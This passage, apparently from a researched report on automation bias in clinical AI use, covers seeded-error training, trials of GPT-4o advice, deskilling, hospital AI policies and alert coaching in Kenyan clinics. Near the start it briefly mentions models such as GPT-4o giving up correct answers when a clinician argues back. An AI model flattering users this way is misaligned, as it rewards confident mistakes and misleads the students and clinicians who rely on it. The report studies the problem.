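Some teachers have the AI ask the questions instead. Ochsner describes a "Socratic" chatbot that responds to a student's diagnosis of a heart attack by asking which features suggested it and which findings would make it less likely. *Human-GenAI collaboration in clinical reasoning education*, a systematic review, describes students defending their lists of diagnoses against a language model that produced plausible counterarguments. Students can use such a tutor even at 2 a.m., when no supervisor is available. But some models change their answers too easily when challenged, as GPT-4o did when a simulated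 clinician argued with it, and a tutor that did the same would reward a student for confidently defending a mistake.

### Seeded errors and debriefing

On the wards, a supervisor has to wait for the AI to be wrong and then notice it. In a simulation, the teacher can plan the mistake. A session might have 12 cases: nine with sound AI advice, two with a seeded error and one in which an alert should have appeared but didn't. Learners know that some advice may be wrong but not which. Each case has four stages:

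1. The learner assesses the patient and writes down a diagnosis.
2. She reads the AI's advice, checks it and gives a final answer.
3. The teacher reveals the correct diagnosis and whether the AI was right.
4. They discuss what made the advice convincing, which finding contradicted it and which check would have caught the error. They also discuss any good advice that she rejected.

Errors used in teaching have to be believable, because students learn nothing from obvious ones, such as a recommendation of antibiotics for a broken wrist. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* describes a randomised trial in which Teng and colleagues exposed 111 students to plausible-sounding errors to see how easily a language model could misinform them. Abdulnour and colleagues cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed a language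 model's wrong answers to clinical cases.

Teachers should score students' responses to right and wrong AI advice separately. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports an experiment in which participants interpreted X-rays before and after seeing AI feedback. Students' accuracy rose by 13.0 points when the AI was right and fell by 9.6 points when it was wrong. Overall it rose by 4.4 points, so a teacher who looked only at the overall change would have concluded that the students were using the AI well.

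The opposite mistake is to reward suspicion. In the 12-case session, a learner who rejected all the advice would catch both seeded errors but also discard nine good answers. To pass, she should have to do well both on cases where the advice is right and on cases where it is wrong. The debriefing should also mention how often the hospital's real tool is wrong, if anyone has measured it, so that learners don't expect as many errors on the wards.

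### A lecture and a case for 185 students

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, tried a simpler version with second-year medical students. The students first heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do. They then worked through a case in a web application, where they ranked possible diagnoses, consulted a built-in chatbot, ranked the diagnoses again and rated how much the AI had influenced their reasoning.

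Of the 185 students, 65 became more accurate after using the AI, 26 became less accurate, and 94 did not change. Overall, accuracy rose significantly, and the students who had done worst at first gained the most. This is partly to be expected, since a student who had already ranked the right diagnosis first couldn't improve.

Students who improved and students who got worse both rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy didn't change. Hayden and colleagues conclude that the students did not appear to distinguish helpful from harmful influence reliably, which is consistent with automation bias. The ratings only weakly support this conclusion. A student who dropped the right diagnosis on the AI's advice and rated its influence as high answered accurately, whether or not she knew the advice had hurt her. To find out whether she knew, the researchers would have had to ask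 whether the advice had made her answer better or worse.

The study can't show what the lecture achieved, because every student was meant to have it. Without the lecture, perhaps 40 students would have got worse, or perhaps still 26. A medical school could easily find out by giving the lecture to a randomly chosen half of the class before the exercise and to the other half afterwards. Trials such as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* address a related question about doctors who have already had AI training.

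Hayden and colleagues recommend adding a teacher-led debriefing, which seems sensible. The 26 students who got worse had just experienced automation bias, or something very like it, and could have learned a lot from comparing their two rankings.

### Losing skills, or never learning them

Teaching clinicians to use AI well could still leave them worse at working without it. Abdulnour and colleagues distinguish three ways this can happen. Deskilling is the loss of a skill a clinician already had, never-skilling is the failure to develop it at all, and mis-skilling is learning the AI's errors or biases as if they were correct. A resident who accepts one wrong answer from the AI shows automation bias. If she then repeats the error with later patients without consulting the AI, she has been mis-skilled.

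The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues covered 1,443 colonoscopies at four Polish centres with highly experienced endoscopists. After about three months of routine AI use, the share of colonoscopies without AI in which doctors found an adenoma fell by about one-fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%.

Sánchez treats the result as a signal because it comes from a single before-and-after study. The patients or the doctors' workload could also have changed between the two periods. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a 2026 review, says that skill degradation "may indeed occur", while *Deskilling dilemma* argues that AI doesn't necessarily deskill clinicians and can help them build skills. Hospitals deciding what to do can also consult *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*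 (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a prospective trial that examined both possibilities in doctors with different levels of experience.

Some lost skills are not worth saving. Ochsner quotes the physician Bob Wachter, who admits that he is no longer good at reading maps, doing long division or hearing the murmur of a narrowed heart valve. Being bad at long division doesn't harm his patients, but clinicians may need to hear murmurs to act on an AI's advice. The software in the Nairobi clinic could only prompt Vyonne Njeri to check the baby's heart, and she had to recognise the whoosh herself.

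Hospitals could protect such skills by requiring some practice without AI. But if they switched the AI off for every tenth patient, doctors would miss adenomas they would have found with it, in about one in seven of the patients examined without it, at the detection rates in the colonoscopy trial described earlier. Endoscopists could instead practise on recorded procedures, marking what they see before the software shows its marks. Radiologists could do the same with stored scans.

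A clinician-first rule already gives clinicians daily practice at diagnosing without AI, and it takes about a minute per patient. Ochsner calls its version "commit-then-consult" and recommends announcing it on the first day of a rotation. It also suggests replacing one written case report per teaching block with an oral presentation, given without notes or AI, because teachers can no longer tell who wrote a report. Students may welcome this. *Integration of Artificial Intelligence Into a Medical Curriculum* found that students who entered one medical school in 2025 valued being able to function without AI more than those who entered in 2024, though only 16 and 21 students answered the two surveys.

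Trainees most need to commit to a diagnosis before consulting the AI, since they can't fall back on skills they never learned. But *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that experienced clinicians aren't equally expert in everything they see. A cardiologist with 20 years' experience may be close to a beginner when a patient shows her an unusual rash. She is unlikely to notice if the AI gets it wrong, and if she asks it every time, she won't learn to recognise the rash herself. If senior doctors were exempt from committing to a diagnosis first, she could skip that step in a case where she needs it.

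## Does training reduce automation bias?

To test whether training reduces automation bias, researchers would have to give trained and untrained clinicians the same wrong advice and compare how often each group accepts it. No published trial appears to have done this. The closest evidence comes from trials in which every physician was trained, and from experiments that tested warnings and lessons on people who aren't clinicians.

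### The Lahore trial of wrong advice

Before their nudge trial, Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians trained to use AI would still follow a chatbot's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which later appeared in *NEJM AI*, reports a trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output.

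Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases and could open or ignore a GPT-4o recommendation for each. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to see the recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, they put errors into three of the six recommendations. They meant the errors to be subtle but clinically significant, and thought the errors "should be identifiable by trained doctors", according to the trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*.

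Three physicians who didn't know which group each answer came from scored the answers. They marked much the same items as in the trial by Goh and colleagues, according to *Trust or Verify?* (2025), an earlier registration from Lahore University of Management Sciences.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (9.1 to 18.9) |
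| Score for most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The preprint gave a slightly wider interval for the reasoning score, from 8.3 to 19.7. Both scores average all six cases, although only three had wrong advice. If the whole loss came from those three cases, physicians lost about 28 points on each. NEJM Clinician reported that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Its wrong advice couldn't mislead physicians who never opened it, so the loss was probably even larger among those who did.

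Twenty hours of training therefore did not make these physicians immune to wrong advice. But the trial can't show whether the training helped, because everyone had it. These physicians lost 14 points overall. If untrained physicians would have lost 28, the course halved the harm. If they would also have lost 14, it did nothing to prevent automation bias, and if they would have lost only 8, it made things worse.

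A course could increase automation bias by teaching physicians to trust AI more. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence* tested general practitioners and internists before and after a course on using AI. The share who thought well-used AI tools were more than 80% accurate at diagnosis and treatment planning nearly tripled after the course. Their competence scores also improved, so the extra trust may have been justified. But physicians who learn to get good answers from a chatbot may have less reason to doubt its later answers.

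### Wrong advice from a colleague

Zwaan and colleagues, who proposed the four-zone framework, object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. If physicians follow a colleague's mistakes as readily as a chatbot's, the Lahore result may have little to do with automation. The trial had no group that received the same errors from a person, so it can't rule this out.

*Do as AI say* tested how 265 physicians responded to advice on chest X-rays. Of these, 138 were radiologists and 127 were trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each diagnosed eight cases from an X-ray, a short history and a piece of advice, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

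Physicians were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, and the label made no significant difference to their accuracy. Each physician saw only two cases with wrong advice. Among the radiologists, 28% misdiagnosed both and another 28% diagnosed both correctly. Among the other physicians, 42% misdiagnosed both and 17% diagnosed both correctly. Two cases are weak evidence about any individual.

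The experiment supports Zwaan and colleagues. However, it had no group without advice, so physicians might have made some of the mistakes anyway. The advice was also much shorter than a typical chatbot answer, which includes paragraphs of reasons and references.

Hospitals have to deal with wrong AI advice whether or not wrong advice from a colleague would do the same damage. But the comparison affects what a course should teach, because if physicians tend to follow any advice, a lecture on how language models work addresses the wrong problem. Practice in checking advice against the patient's findings would help with suggestions from both chatbots and consultants.

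The radiologists in the experiment also rated advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it just as often. A course that makes clinicians more sceptical about AI could therefore change how they rate its advice without changing their diagnoses. The researchers suggest letting physicians work through test cases chosen to show a system's strengths and weaknesses before they start using it.

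### The Lahore trial of access to GPT-4o

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, another trial by the Lahore group, published in *Nature Health*, randomly assigned 60 physicians in Pakistan to use conventional resources alone or with GPT-4o. They had 75 minutes for up to six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to recognise AI errors, according to the university (LUMS) itself. The trial therefore had no untrained group for comparison, though it may seem at first to show that training works.

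Among the 58 who finished, physicians with GPT-4o averaged 71.4% and those without it averaged 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2), and the groups took about the same time per case. The researchers conclude that the result underlines the need for AI education, but both groups had the same education and differed only in their access to the model. GPT-4o helped trained physicians, but the trial did not test how much it would have helped untrained ones.

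In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians without such training gained only 2 points from GPT-4. The difference between the two trials is large even after allowing for how good each model was. In Lahore, the model alone scored 11.5 points more than the physicians who used it and about 39 more than those with conventional resources, so the physicians with access gained about 70% of what they could have gained by copying the model's answers. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, that share was about one-eighth.

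Training may explain part of the difference in results, but the trials also differed in other ways. Without AI, the Lahore physicians scored 43% and the American physicians 74%, and people struggling with a case have more reason to accept help. The Lahore physicians also used a newer model. Copying a good model's answers would have raised their scores without making them better at noticing its errors.

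LUMS reports that physicians outperformed the AI in 31% of cases. Lead researcher Ihsan Ayyub Qazi said these cases involved "red flags" and contextual factors that the AI seemed to miss. They would make good teaching material because the physicians had something to add.

The 27.5-point gain also makes the first trial's result harder to interpret, because the comparison group had sound advice on all six cases. A physician in the other group who spotted all three errors and rejected the faulty advice would have shown no automation bias, but she would have had no help on half of her cases. If sound advice would have raised her score by 27.5 points per case, as in the *Nature Health* trial, not having it on those three cases would have lowered her average by almost 14 points, which is the whole difference between the groups.

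The physicians probably did not behave like this, given how often clinicians in other experiments followed wrong advice. The two trials also had different participants, and the help may have been more valuable in one than in the other. Still, under the registered plan, a larger gap between the groups counts as a sign of stronger automation bias, even though some of that gap may reflect help that physicians missed. A third group without AI advice would have made it possible to separate the two effects.

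### Experiments with warnings

A warning is a very short form of training, and researchers can easily give it to some people and not others. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports three experiments in which members of the public and students pretended to be clinicians. They judged whether a tissue sample contained more dark or more light cells, which determined whether the imaginary patient had a disease. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples and mislabelled ten, all with the same mix of cells.

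The table gives participants' error rates on the samples that the AI labelled wrongly.

| Experiment | Participants | Warned | Not warned | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 175 | 13% | 29% | – |
| 2. General warning that AI can be biased and make errors | 198 | 17% | 30% | – |
| 3. Same general warning | 243 | 32% | 35% | 4% |

In the first experiment, a third group, which read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, made errors on 20% of these samples. The warned and unwarned groups differed most clearly in the second half of the task, when unwarned participants had begun to follow the AI more. The warning didn't make people noticeably worse on samples where the AI was right. But doubting the AI took little effort because they could check those samples by looking at them, whereas a doctor who doubts a correct diagnosis may have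 to order a scan.

The third experiment repeated the second and added a group without AI. This time the warning made no significant difference while the AI gave advice, and people with AI made about eight times as many errors on these samples as people without it. After the researchers switched the AI off, warned participants made the same mistake 15% of the time and unwarned participants made it 24% of the time. That difference wasn't significant either, although only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never had AI.

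The unwarned participants in the first experiment estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%, yet they followed its mistakes more than anyone else did. Knowing the approximate error rate didn't protect them, which supports the tool-specific training described earlier. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* lists such training, on "situation-specific reliability", among possible remedies for automation bias.

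### Lessons for students, pilots and operators

Lessons in AI literacy have had mixed results outside medicine. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. It cites a 2025 preprint titled *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*.

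Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tested a lesson in AI literacy and prompting on people who discussed a ranking task with a chatbot. The lesson made the chatbot less likely to repeat users' own incorrect rankings, so its advice improved. But users' mistakes still appeared in the chatbot's answers, and when they did, the users' final performance was worse. The researchers conclude that literacy and prompting may not be enough to give people independent advice. This is another reason for clinicians to practise asking questions without naming a diagnosis, and for hospitals to build tools that make this easy.

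Training also doesn't guarantee that medical students will recognise an AI's errors. *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model* cites research by Waldock and colleagues in which students identified errors with only 56% accuracy after specific training. How bad this is depends on how many of the outputs were wrong. If half were, students could have scored 50% by guessing.

The most relevant comparisons of trained and untrained people predate chatbots. In a simulated flight task, Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that teaching people about automation bias and the errors it causes reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people supervise a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had experienced some of the aid's rare failures during training later checked its advice more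 thoroughly, though still not completely.

These results support using the seeded-error exercises described earlier rather than a lecture alone. They also suggest that clinicians would have to practise separately for alerts that fail to appear. However, neither experiment involved clinicians, and checking a gauge is much easier than checking a diagnosis.

### Does seniority protect clinicians?

Hospitals might not need to train everyone if experienced clinicians could already spot bad AI advice. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they can. In the study, 259 Swedish medical students and primary care physicians classified 21 photographs of children's eardrums as showing a normal ear, fluid behind the eardrum or an acute infection. The distinction matters because doctors who overdiagnose acute infections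 prescribe too many antibiotics.

Participants then saw the same photographs in a new order, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had invented the suggestions, making 18 right and three wrong. Each cell in the last two columns gives accuracy without the suggestions, then with them.

| Clinical experience | Number | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
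| Medical students | 73 | 69%, then 83% | 35%, then 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 78 | 64%, then 81% | 40%, then 24% |
| 6 to 10 years | 74 | 67%, then 83% | 42%, then 27% |
| 11 years or more | 34 | 71%, then 87% | 56%, then 36% |

The most experienced physicians were the most accurate throughout, but wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 20 percentage points, at least as much as it lowered any other group's. By that measure, experience gave no protection. Hedman and colleagues instead conclude that less experienced physicians were more often misled. They base this on a ratio that compares errors with and without AI, which was 1.2 for the least experienced physicians and 0.9 for the most experienced. The most experienced group gave only about 100 answers on photographs with wrong advice, so either reading could be wrong.

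In the same study, participants who had chosen the wrong diagnosis switched to the AI's correct one 51% of the time, and those who had been right switched to the AI's wrong one 54% of the time. Bad advice was therefore about as persuasive as good advice. Overall accuracy still rose from 64% to 75% because most of the advice was good.

Seniority seemed far more protective in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, the simulation with 20 radiology residents. They read 15 invented breast imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and recommended what to do next. Residents in their first three years chose correctly 77.3% of the time when the estimate was sound and 45.3% when it was wrong. For those in their fourth or fifth year, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%.

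The senior residents also knew when to distrust the AI. On a five-point scale, their median confidence in its estimates fell from 5 when the estimates were right to 1 when they were wrong. Junior residents' confidence fell only from 4 to 3. When the AI rated a cancer as low risk, juniors recommended the right management in only 48% of cases, compared with 92% when its estimate was right.

The two studies' results may differ because experience doesn't guarantee skill. All the senior residents had completed a rotation in breast imaging, so they had recent, supervised teaching in this task. The most experienced Swedish physicians recognised fluid behind the eardrum only 54% of the time without AI, so years of looking into ears hadn't made them good at it. If this explanation is right, a clinician needs to know the task well enough to see what is wrong with the AI's advice.

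The residents' task also made errors easier to notice. They read written findings instead of interpreting images, and the false estimates differed from the sound ones by at least 33 percentage points. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists had to judge the images themselves, and wrong suggestions misled many of them.

Other studies also show mixed results. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback lowered qualified radiographers' accuracy by 4.3 points, less than half the drop among students. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports that clinicians were right 62.5% of the time with correct AI suggestions and 40.0% with incorrect ones, and that trainees relied on the AI differently from fully trained clinicians. But in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical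 Decision Support Systems*, the effect of AI on overall accuracy did not differ significantly between highly experienced and early-career dermatologists.

In *Do as AI say*, more experienced radiologists were more accurate, but nothing the researchers measured, including experience, predicted who would follow wrong advice. A hospital therefore can't tell from a doctor's years of experience whether she needs training. It could learn more by testing her on a few cases from her own field that include deliberately wrong AI advice.

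The residents' results also suggest that ordinary clinical teaching may prevent more automation bias than teaching about AI. A junior resident who has completed a breast imaging rotation has learned why a particular lump needs a biopsy, and can apply that knowledge whatever number the AI displays. The simulation can't confirm this, because the senior residents also had more years of practice.

### Trials of newer models

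Most of this evidence comes from studies that used old models or invented AI systems. Both Lahore trials used GPT-4o, the breast imaging cases came from GPT-4 Turbo, and the AI systems in the eardrum and tissue-sample experiments were invented. This matters less than it would in a trial of accuracy, because these experiments measure how people respond to a planted error.

Clinicians may check newer models' answers less if errors become rarer. A course can also go out of date. For example, one that mainly trains doctors to spot invented references will be less useful once models stop inventing them.

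Few trials have tested whether training reduces automation bias. Qazi and colleagues used ChatGPT-5.1 in their nudge trial, but every participant had training, so there was no untrained group for comparison. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study in which people diagnosed chest images with one of two kinds of AI assistance. GPT-5, working from radiologists' written descriptions, was right 76% of the time, while GPT-4o, working from the images themselves, was right 27% of the time. According to the headline, the readers' expertise affected the results, but this was expertise in reading images, not training in AI.

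### A trial that would answer the question

A trial could answer the question by varying both the training and the advice. Researchers would recruit physicians who had never taken an AI course and randomly assign half to take one. The rest would take an equally long course on something else and could take the AI course after the trial. Within each half, researchers would then randomly assign physicians to see right or wrong advice on the same cases. This two-by-two design produces four groups.

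The following scores are invented. They show two ways in which a course might appear to work.

| | Right advice | Wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 85% | 57% | 28 points |
| Trained, course A | 84% | 71% | 13 points |
| Trained, course B | 74% | 68% | 6 points |

Course B produces the smallest gap, but mostly by making physicians suspicious of the advice. They gained 11 points when it was wrong and lost 11 when it was right. Researchers who measured automation bias by the gap alone would still choose course B over course A, which taught physicians to tell right advice from wrong. With a tool that is wrong in one case out of ten, physicians would average 82.2% without training, 82.7% after course A and 73.4% after course B.

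Even course A raises the average by only half a point, because wrong advice is rare. It could still be worthwhile if the errors it prevents are dangerous, so the researchers should also count how many patients would have been seriously harmed.

A trial to test whether training reduces automation bias would have to be much larger than the ones in Lahore. Qazi and colleagues measured the loss from wrong advice among 44 trained physicians to within about 5 points. If they had added 44 untrained physicians, they could have measured the difference between the two groups' losses to within about 7 points, which is too imprecise to detect reliably that training had halved a 14-point loss. For an 80% chance of detecting it, they would need roughly 180 physicians in total, assuming that scores varied as much as in the original trial.

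The result would be more useful if every physician also solved some cases without AI advice, so that the researchers could distinguish failure to use good advice from misplaced trust in bad advice. They could also plant errors that current models have made, and include a case in which an expected alert doesn't appear. They should wait at least a month after the course before testing physicians, because those who have just heard about chatbots' mistakes will be looking for them.

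The hardest part of a trial may be finding untrained physicians. By 2026, most US physicians were using AI in some way, so the comparison group would have plenty of experience with the tools and lack only the course. That is the right comparison for a hospital, because its staff will use AI whether or not it trains them. A hospital that can't teach everyone at once could run the trial itself by drawing lots for who takes the course first and testing all its doctors before the second group starts.

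## Do clinicians follow the guidelines?

A hospital's AI guideline can protect patients from wrong advice only if clinicians know about it, follow it, and become less likely to accept wrong advice as a result. Surveys give a fair idea of how many clinicians know their hospital's policy. There is much less evidence on whether they follow it, and none of the surveys or deployments below tested whether a written guideline reduces reliance on wrong advice.

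### Who knows the policy

Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026) includes a March 2026 Ipsos poll of 203 doctors and 152 nurses in the United States. Only 27% said their organisation had a published policy on the authorised use of generative AI, up from 21% in 2025.

More than 27% of hospitals may have a policy, because a doctor who answers "no" may work for a hospital that put its policy on the intranet without announcing it. To count policies, researchers would have to ask the hospitals.

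Even clinicians who knew of a policy often didn't know what was in it. Among all those who knew of one, 63% understood how privacy rules applied to AI, and 51% knew of a list of approved and unapproved tools. Only 35% knew of guidelines on checking AI output for accuracy, and 22% reported a policy that separates clinicians' responsibilities from those of AI tools. Some of their policies may not have covered these points.

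On these figures, about 9% of all the clinicians surveyed knew of a rule on checking AI answers. Even if all of them followed the rule, and doing so halved the wrong advice they accepted, clinicians as a whole would accept only about 5% less wrong advice, assuming nobody else changed. A hospital in this position would gain more from telling clinicians about its rule than from improving the wording.

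Clinicians can also check an AI's answers without knowing of any rule, and 77% said they did, mostly by looking in a database such as UpToDate or PubMed or opening the AI's citations. But these are self-reports, and opening a citation wouldn't have revealed that the woman with the bladder infection was taking methotrexate.

An earlier survey from the same company found similarly low awareness. Wolters Kluwer (2026) reports that 29% of health care providers knew their organisation's main AI policies, compared with 17% of administrators, even though administrators were about three times as likely to help write them. HMP Global Learning Network's *Survey finds widespread use shadow AI US health care* includes an explanation from Peter Bonis, Wolters Kluwer's chief medical officer. He suggests that providers who know the rules for AI scribes may think they know the whole policy, in which case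 the 29% figure overstates their awareness.

Both surveys come from Wolters Kluwer, which, as Healthcare Dive points out, sells its own AI decision support. The company has a commercial interest in the results because hospitals that worry about confused staff and unauthorised chatbots are more likely to buy an approved product. The figures may still be accurate, but an independent survey would be more convincing.

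### Unapproved use

Unapproved use, often called shadow AI, is the clearest sign that clinicians aren't following a policy. The earlier survey, which CITE Research carried out in December 2025, covered 518 people, half of them providers and half administrators. According to Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*, 40% had come across an unauthorised tool at work and 17% had used one (15% of doctors and 19% of administrators).

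One in ten respondents said they had used an unauthorised tool for direct patient care. This is puzzling because half of the respondents were administrators and only 15% of the doctors reported any unauthorised use. Some administrators may have counted tasks such as scheduling as patient care.

The true rate of unapproved use could be well above 17%, because doctors can't report breaking a rule they don't know about, and some who do know the rule will not want to admit breaking it. Bagla and colleagues studied a teaching hospital that had endorsed no AI system, and found that two-thirds of the hospitalists who responded used AI in their clinical work.

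Half of the respondents in the December survey gave faster work as a reason for using unauthorised tools. Among providers, curiosity ranked slightly above better functionality as a reason. PharmiWeb's *Wolters Kluwer survey highlights threat of shadow AI in healthcare* (2026), which appears to describe the same survey for British readers, adds that one in three said they lacked approved tools or that the approved ones couldn't do what they needed.

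Clinicians who use an approved tool may still not follow a consultation protocol. In the supervised trial by Everett and colleagues, 6 of 70 physicians departed from their instructions. The share would presumably be higher on an unsupervised night shift.

### Would a ban drive AI use into secrecy?

Critics of bans argue that clinicians will still use AI on their own phones, where the hospital can't log their questions and supervisors can't correct their habits. The survey partly supports them, because people who lack an approved tool may well look for another. But it can't show that bans cause secrecy, because it didn't compare hospitals that ban AI with hospitals that allow it. An approved tool also won't satisfy clinicians who are curious about a new chatbot or find the approved one slow.

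There is a good case for some restriction. As Arnett reports in the trade magazine *24×7*, the US patient safety organisation ECRI ranked misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard for 2026. ECRI asked several chatbots whether staff could place a return electrode, a pad that carries current away from the body during surgery, over a patient's shoulder blade. Several answered yes, although this placement can increase the risk of burns.

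A ban on public chatbots could reduce harm even if some doctors kept using them secretly. Suppose it cut the share of doctors using them from 50% to 20%, and those 20% consulted them as often as before. Total harm from wrong advice would fall unless each secret consultation was at least two and a half times as risky as an open one. But patients would also lose the benefit of any good advice that the doctors who stopped would have received.

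Some hospitals avoid this choice by offering their own chatbot. Boston Children's Hospital built a secure one as an alternative to public tools, and about a third of its early users were clinicians. Stanford Medicine Children's Health has a similar chatbot, mainly for non-clinical staff, who have used it around 350,000 times. Half of the conversations came from 5% of users, and the most common requests were for help editing text.

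These numbers show that staff will use an approved chatbot, but not whether they stopped using public ones. For clinical questions, the strongest argument for an approved tool is that the hospital can log how it is used. The hospital could then restrict other tools and find out how clinicians handle the approved tool's answers.

### Coaching clinicians to act on alerts

Penda Health, which runs the Nairobi clinics where Vyonne Njeri works, has described in detail how it changed clinicians' response to AI advice. It already had some experience of putting written guidelines into practice, having built reminders for some common conditions into the patient record in 2019 and 2020. Within a year, adherence to treatment guidelines was over 90%, against a national baseline of 40%, according to Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Penda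 was running other quality programmes at the same time, so the high adherence can't be credited to the reminders alone.

The first version of the AI tool AI Consult had a button that clinicians pressed when they wanted feedback. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The second version checks the notes automatically. It shows a green tick when it detects no problem, a yellow bell for moderate concerns and a red pop-up for serious ones. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert but can leave their plan unchanged.

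In early 2025 Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the second version. For the other half, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. Managers tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the software's last assessment of at least one part was still red. This is a share of all visits, so the 35% mentioned earlier does not strictly measure how often clinicians ignored warnings.

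During the first month, clinicians received training but no systematic coaching. At the start, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts were leaving about as many problems unresolved as those who couldn't. Penda then did several things:

- A respected colleague at each clinic coached the others, and managers offered one-to-one help.
- Clinical leaders presented real cases in which a clinician had acted on a red alert and improved a patient's care.
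- Coaches asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit. Some had been writing them afterwards, when the patient might already have collected the medicine.
- Each clinician saw her own rate and how it compared with her colleagues'. Many were surprised.

The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. In the first month, clinicians with the tool made 4.3% fewer treatment errors than those without it, which was not a significant difference. The 13% reduction reported earlier comes from the coaching period.

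Penda also improved the software during the first month. Alerts had been slow and sometimes hard to see, and engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. So the study can't separate the effect of coaching from that of a better tool. OpenAI, whose model the software used, funded the study and helped write it.

The left-in-red rate is also a poor guide to appropriate reliance, because it improves whenever clinicians clear an alert, whether or not the alert is right. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the visits. They found a significant diagnostic error in 46% of those where the diagnosis was left in red, so more than half of those diagnoses were acceptable. They also found a significant treatment error in 34% of those where the treatment was left in green. A clinician who trusted the green tick would have had no prompt to look for those errors.

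One clinician who had recorded that a patient was vomiting everything complained that the tool still flagged injections in red. Switching to tablets might have cleared the alert and improved the clinician's score, but the patient would have vomited up the medicine. By the end of the study, at least a tenth of clinicians with the tool had a rate of zero. Some of them may have been very good, and others may have been accepting every alert.

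### Wrong advice in routine care

A review of the earlier version provides the closest thing to a measure of automation bias in these clinics. For *Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support*, trained physicians examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8%). Of these recommendations, 67 appeared in the clinician's final notes. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) adds that almost half of the harmful recommendations concerned inappropriate medicines, and that a follow-up review found no resulting harm to patients.

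Clinicians may have written some of those 67 plans before they saw the AI's advice, so the tool didn't necessarily cause them all. Clinicians were generally reluctant to use the tool, leaving their notes unchanged in 62% of encounters, yet more than half of the harmful recommendations still ended up in the notes.

Penda's own quality team had also audited the earlier version. It could rate 99 outputs and judged none of them harmful, whereas a rate of 7.8% would have meant about eight. The outside physicians may have been stricter, or the tool may have changed between the two reviews. A hospital that audits its own tool should ask outsiders to rate some of the same cases.

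The later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, found mostly the opposite problem. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 encounters, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of the clinicians' 1,000 decisions unjustified.

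Only 82 pieces of advice were neutral or worse, so even if clinicians rejected all 82, they also rejected at least 150 sound ones. A guideline that only told them to be more sceptical would probably have made their care worse.

The researchers used no incentives or enforcement to get clinicians to follow the tool. However, the trial began four days after the coaching study ended, in the same network of clinics, so some participants had presumably been coached. The University of Birmingham cautions that the results may not apply in richer countries, where standards of care are already high.

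In the Nigerian study by Abaluck and colleagues, health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of patients after receiving the model's feedback and were very satisfied with its recommendations. Neither result shows that the new prescriptions were better, so the researchers had physicians examine the same patients.

### The problem with acceptance rates

Many hospitals could easily count how often clinicians accept an AI tool's advice, but the count depends on what qualifies as acceptance. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians fully followed 20% of the advice and at least partly followed 77%.

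Even when it is clearly defined, the rate doesn't show whether clinicians rely on the tool appropriately. Suppose three wards each receive 100 recommendations, 90 right and 10 wrong.

| Ward | Right advice accepted (of 90) | Wrong advice accepted (of 10) | Overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0 | 90% |
| B | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| C | 80 | 10 | 90% |
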